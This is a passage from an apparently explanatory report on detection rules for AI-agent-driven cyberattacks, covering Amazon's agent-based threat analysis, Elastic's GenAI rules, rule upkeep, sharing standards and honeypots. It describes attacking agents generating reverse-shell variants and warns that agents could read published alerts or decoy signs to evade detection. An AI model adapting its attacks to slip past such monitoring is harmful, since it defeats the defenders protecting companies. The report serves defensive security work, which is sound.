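A new rule should run silently at first, so that staff can see what it would have flagged. A company with 20,000 sessions a day would need about 17 days to collect the 333,000 harmless sessions in the earlier calculation. After that, it might let the rule alert an analyst. It should let the rule block sign-ins automatically only if it can tolerate the occasional failed backup.

There seems to be no public record of a detection rule in everyday use that came from a controlled trial of a cyber agent. The closest case is Amazon's Autonomous Threat Analysis, in which some AI agents attack isolated copies of Amazon's systems while others check whether existing rules detect the attacks and write better rules. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the system can test more than 200 hacking methods in 90 minutes. In one case described in ZenML's *AI-Powered Autonomous Threat Analysis for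 Cybersecurity at Scale* (2025), the attacking agents produced 37 working versions of a reverse shell, a program that connects from the victim's machine to the attacker and accepts commands. The defending agents then improved the rule for detecting such programs.

Amazon tested the improved rule on 64 versions of the attack and an hour of production data. It caught every attack and raised no false alarms. This is a good result, but the test was short. Even if the hour was typical and covered everything the rule would monitor, the true rate of false alarms could still plausibly be as high as three an hour, or 72 a day. The 64 versions also came from Amazon's own system, so the test covered a range of code more than a range of attackers.

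People at Amazon have to approve each rule before deployment, but ZenML's account does not state whether they approved this one. The system has a different aim from the trials in earlier sections. Amazon uses agents to produce many versions of a known technique, and the resulting rule should detect a reverse shell whether a person or an agent uses it.

Elastic's rules about AI tools are in use, but they monitor tools on a company's own machines rather than agents attacking from outside. Trials could check the assumptions behind some of these rules. For example, *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity* detects AI tools that encode or compress data and then connect to the network, on the assumption that legitimate AI tools rarely do this. Running a benign backup agent twenty times would quickly test that assumption, because the agent has to compress a folder and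 send it somewhere.

### How long a rule lasts

Rules stop working for several reasons, and each needs a different response. Attackers may change their behavior, and some details, such as a tool's default label, are easy to change. Harmless activity may also change, so that a rule that still detects attacks starts to raise false alarms. This happened to the PowerShell rule that Sophos adjusted, which was more than five years old, when coding agents started to format their commands as some malware does. A rule can also break when a software update renames a field in the log.

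The original recordings help show why a detection rule has stopped working well. If the team replays its 20 attack runs through a company's current log system and the rule no longer fires, something in the logging has broken. If the rule fires on the old recordings but not on runs with a new model, attackers who use that model may have changed their methods. If it fires on both but analysts keep dismissing the alerts, harmless activity has probably changed. A long period without alerts is not a reason to delete a rule, because attacks on one company's backup account should be rare.

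Much of the work is therefore upkeep. Elastic created its rule on sensitive files in December 2025 and was still revising it in late September 2026. In October it updated a related rule, *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* (2025), which checks for tampering with an AI tool's settings. The university team could set a review date six months ahead and rerun the trial when a major new model comes out. Before removing a failing rule, the team can move it back from blocking to alerting, and then to silent recording, which might still help an investigator later.

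### Sharing rules and data

Mittelsteadt and colleagues think current public alerts about AI-driven attacks are too slow and too vague to help other defenders. The alerts often give a product name without the model version and seldom include traces that a company could search for. They propose a common standard under which each alert would include the exact model, the software that directed it, and how much of the attack was automated. The standard would give high priority to techniques and tool use, and low priority to file hashes and internet addresses, since 79% of the attacks detected in 2025 involved no malware. Tools may be fairly durable signs because an intruder inside a network has a limited choice of them.

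The standard should also require an estimate of how often each trace appears in harmless activity. Without one, a company that receives the backup-account rule can't tell whether to expect one false alarm a month or a thousand.

Alerts would reach everyone, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues also want a place where companies can combine signs that mean little separately. Their proposed Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange would collect data from model providers and cloud companies around the world. It is based on the Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to fight fraud. That exchange has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and about 60% of the signals it shares are new to the organizations that receive them.

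Privacy and competition law could slow such an exchange, because the most useful data may include customers' conversations with AI models. Trial data would avoid most of these problems, since an imitation company has no customers. A university could share complete, labeled logs of both attacks and harmless work, after removing anything that would help someone repeat an attack. Sharing these logs could be a good way to start an exchange before the remaining legal questions are settled.

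Amazon's MadPot, a collection of honeypots with tens of thousands of sensors, can add protective rules to Amazon's security services within 30 minutes of identifying a new threat. Amazon says the sensors receive more than 100 million connection attempts a day, and that about 500,000 of these prove malicious. When malware arrives, MadPot runs it in isolation to see what it does.

This speed matters most for traces that attackers change often. If an attacker switches addresses every six hours, a rule that arrives after 30 minutes is useful for five and a half hours, and one that arrives the next day is useless. MadPot can act quickly with little risk of false alarms because honest users have little reason to visit a decoy. The backup-account rule needs weeks of testing on harmless sessions, but it should stay useful much longer. An exchange would probably need a fast channel for addresses and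 files, and a slower one for behavior.

### Publishing rules that attackers can read

Attackers can also read public detection rules, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that agents may read alerts and adapt to them. Honeypot tests by Cordeiro and colleagues provide some evidence that this would work, since agents given a list of known signs were far better at recognizing decoys. A published list of what gives agents away could be just as useful to an attacker, who would only need to paste it into the agent's instructions.

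Secrecy has a drawback too, because it leaves most companies without the rule. Suppose 10,000 companies are equally likely targets, and 100 of them share a private rule that catches 90% of the attacks against them. Those 100 companies catch 0.9% of all attacks. If publication leads 3,000 companies to adopt the rule, and attackers adapt until it catches only 45%, those companies will catch 13.5% of all attacks. More attacks would be caught with publication than with secrecy unless the rule's success rate fell below 3%.

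The example favors publication partly because it treats all targets alike. If the 100 companies run power stations, losing half their protection could matter more than everything the others gain. The example also assumes that 3,000 companies would install the rule and deal with its alerts, but small companies often have nobody to do this.

The decision to publish a rule should depend mostly on what an attacker must do to avoid it. An attacker can avoid a rule that looks for a tool's default label by changing one setting, so defenders might share that rule privately and use it while it still works. To avoid the backup account rule, an attacker who has read it must first find and break into a machine the account normally uses. This takes time and gives the defender another chance to notice the attack, so the university team can publish its rule with little risk.
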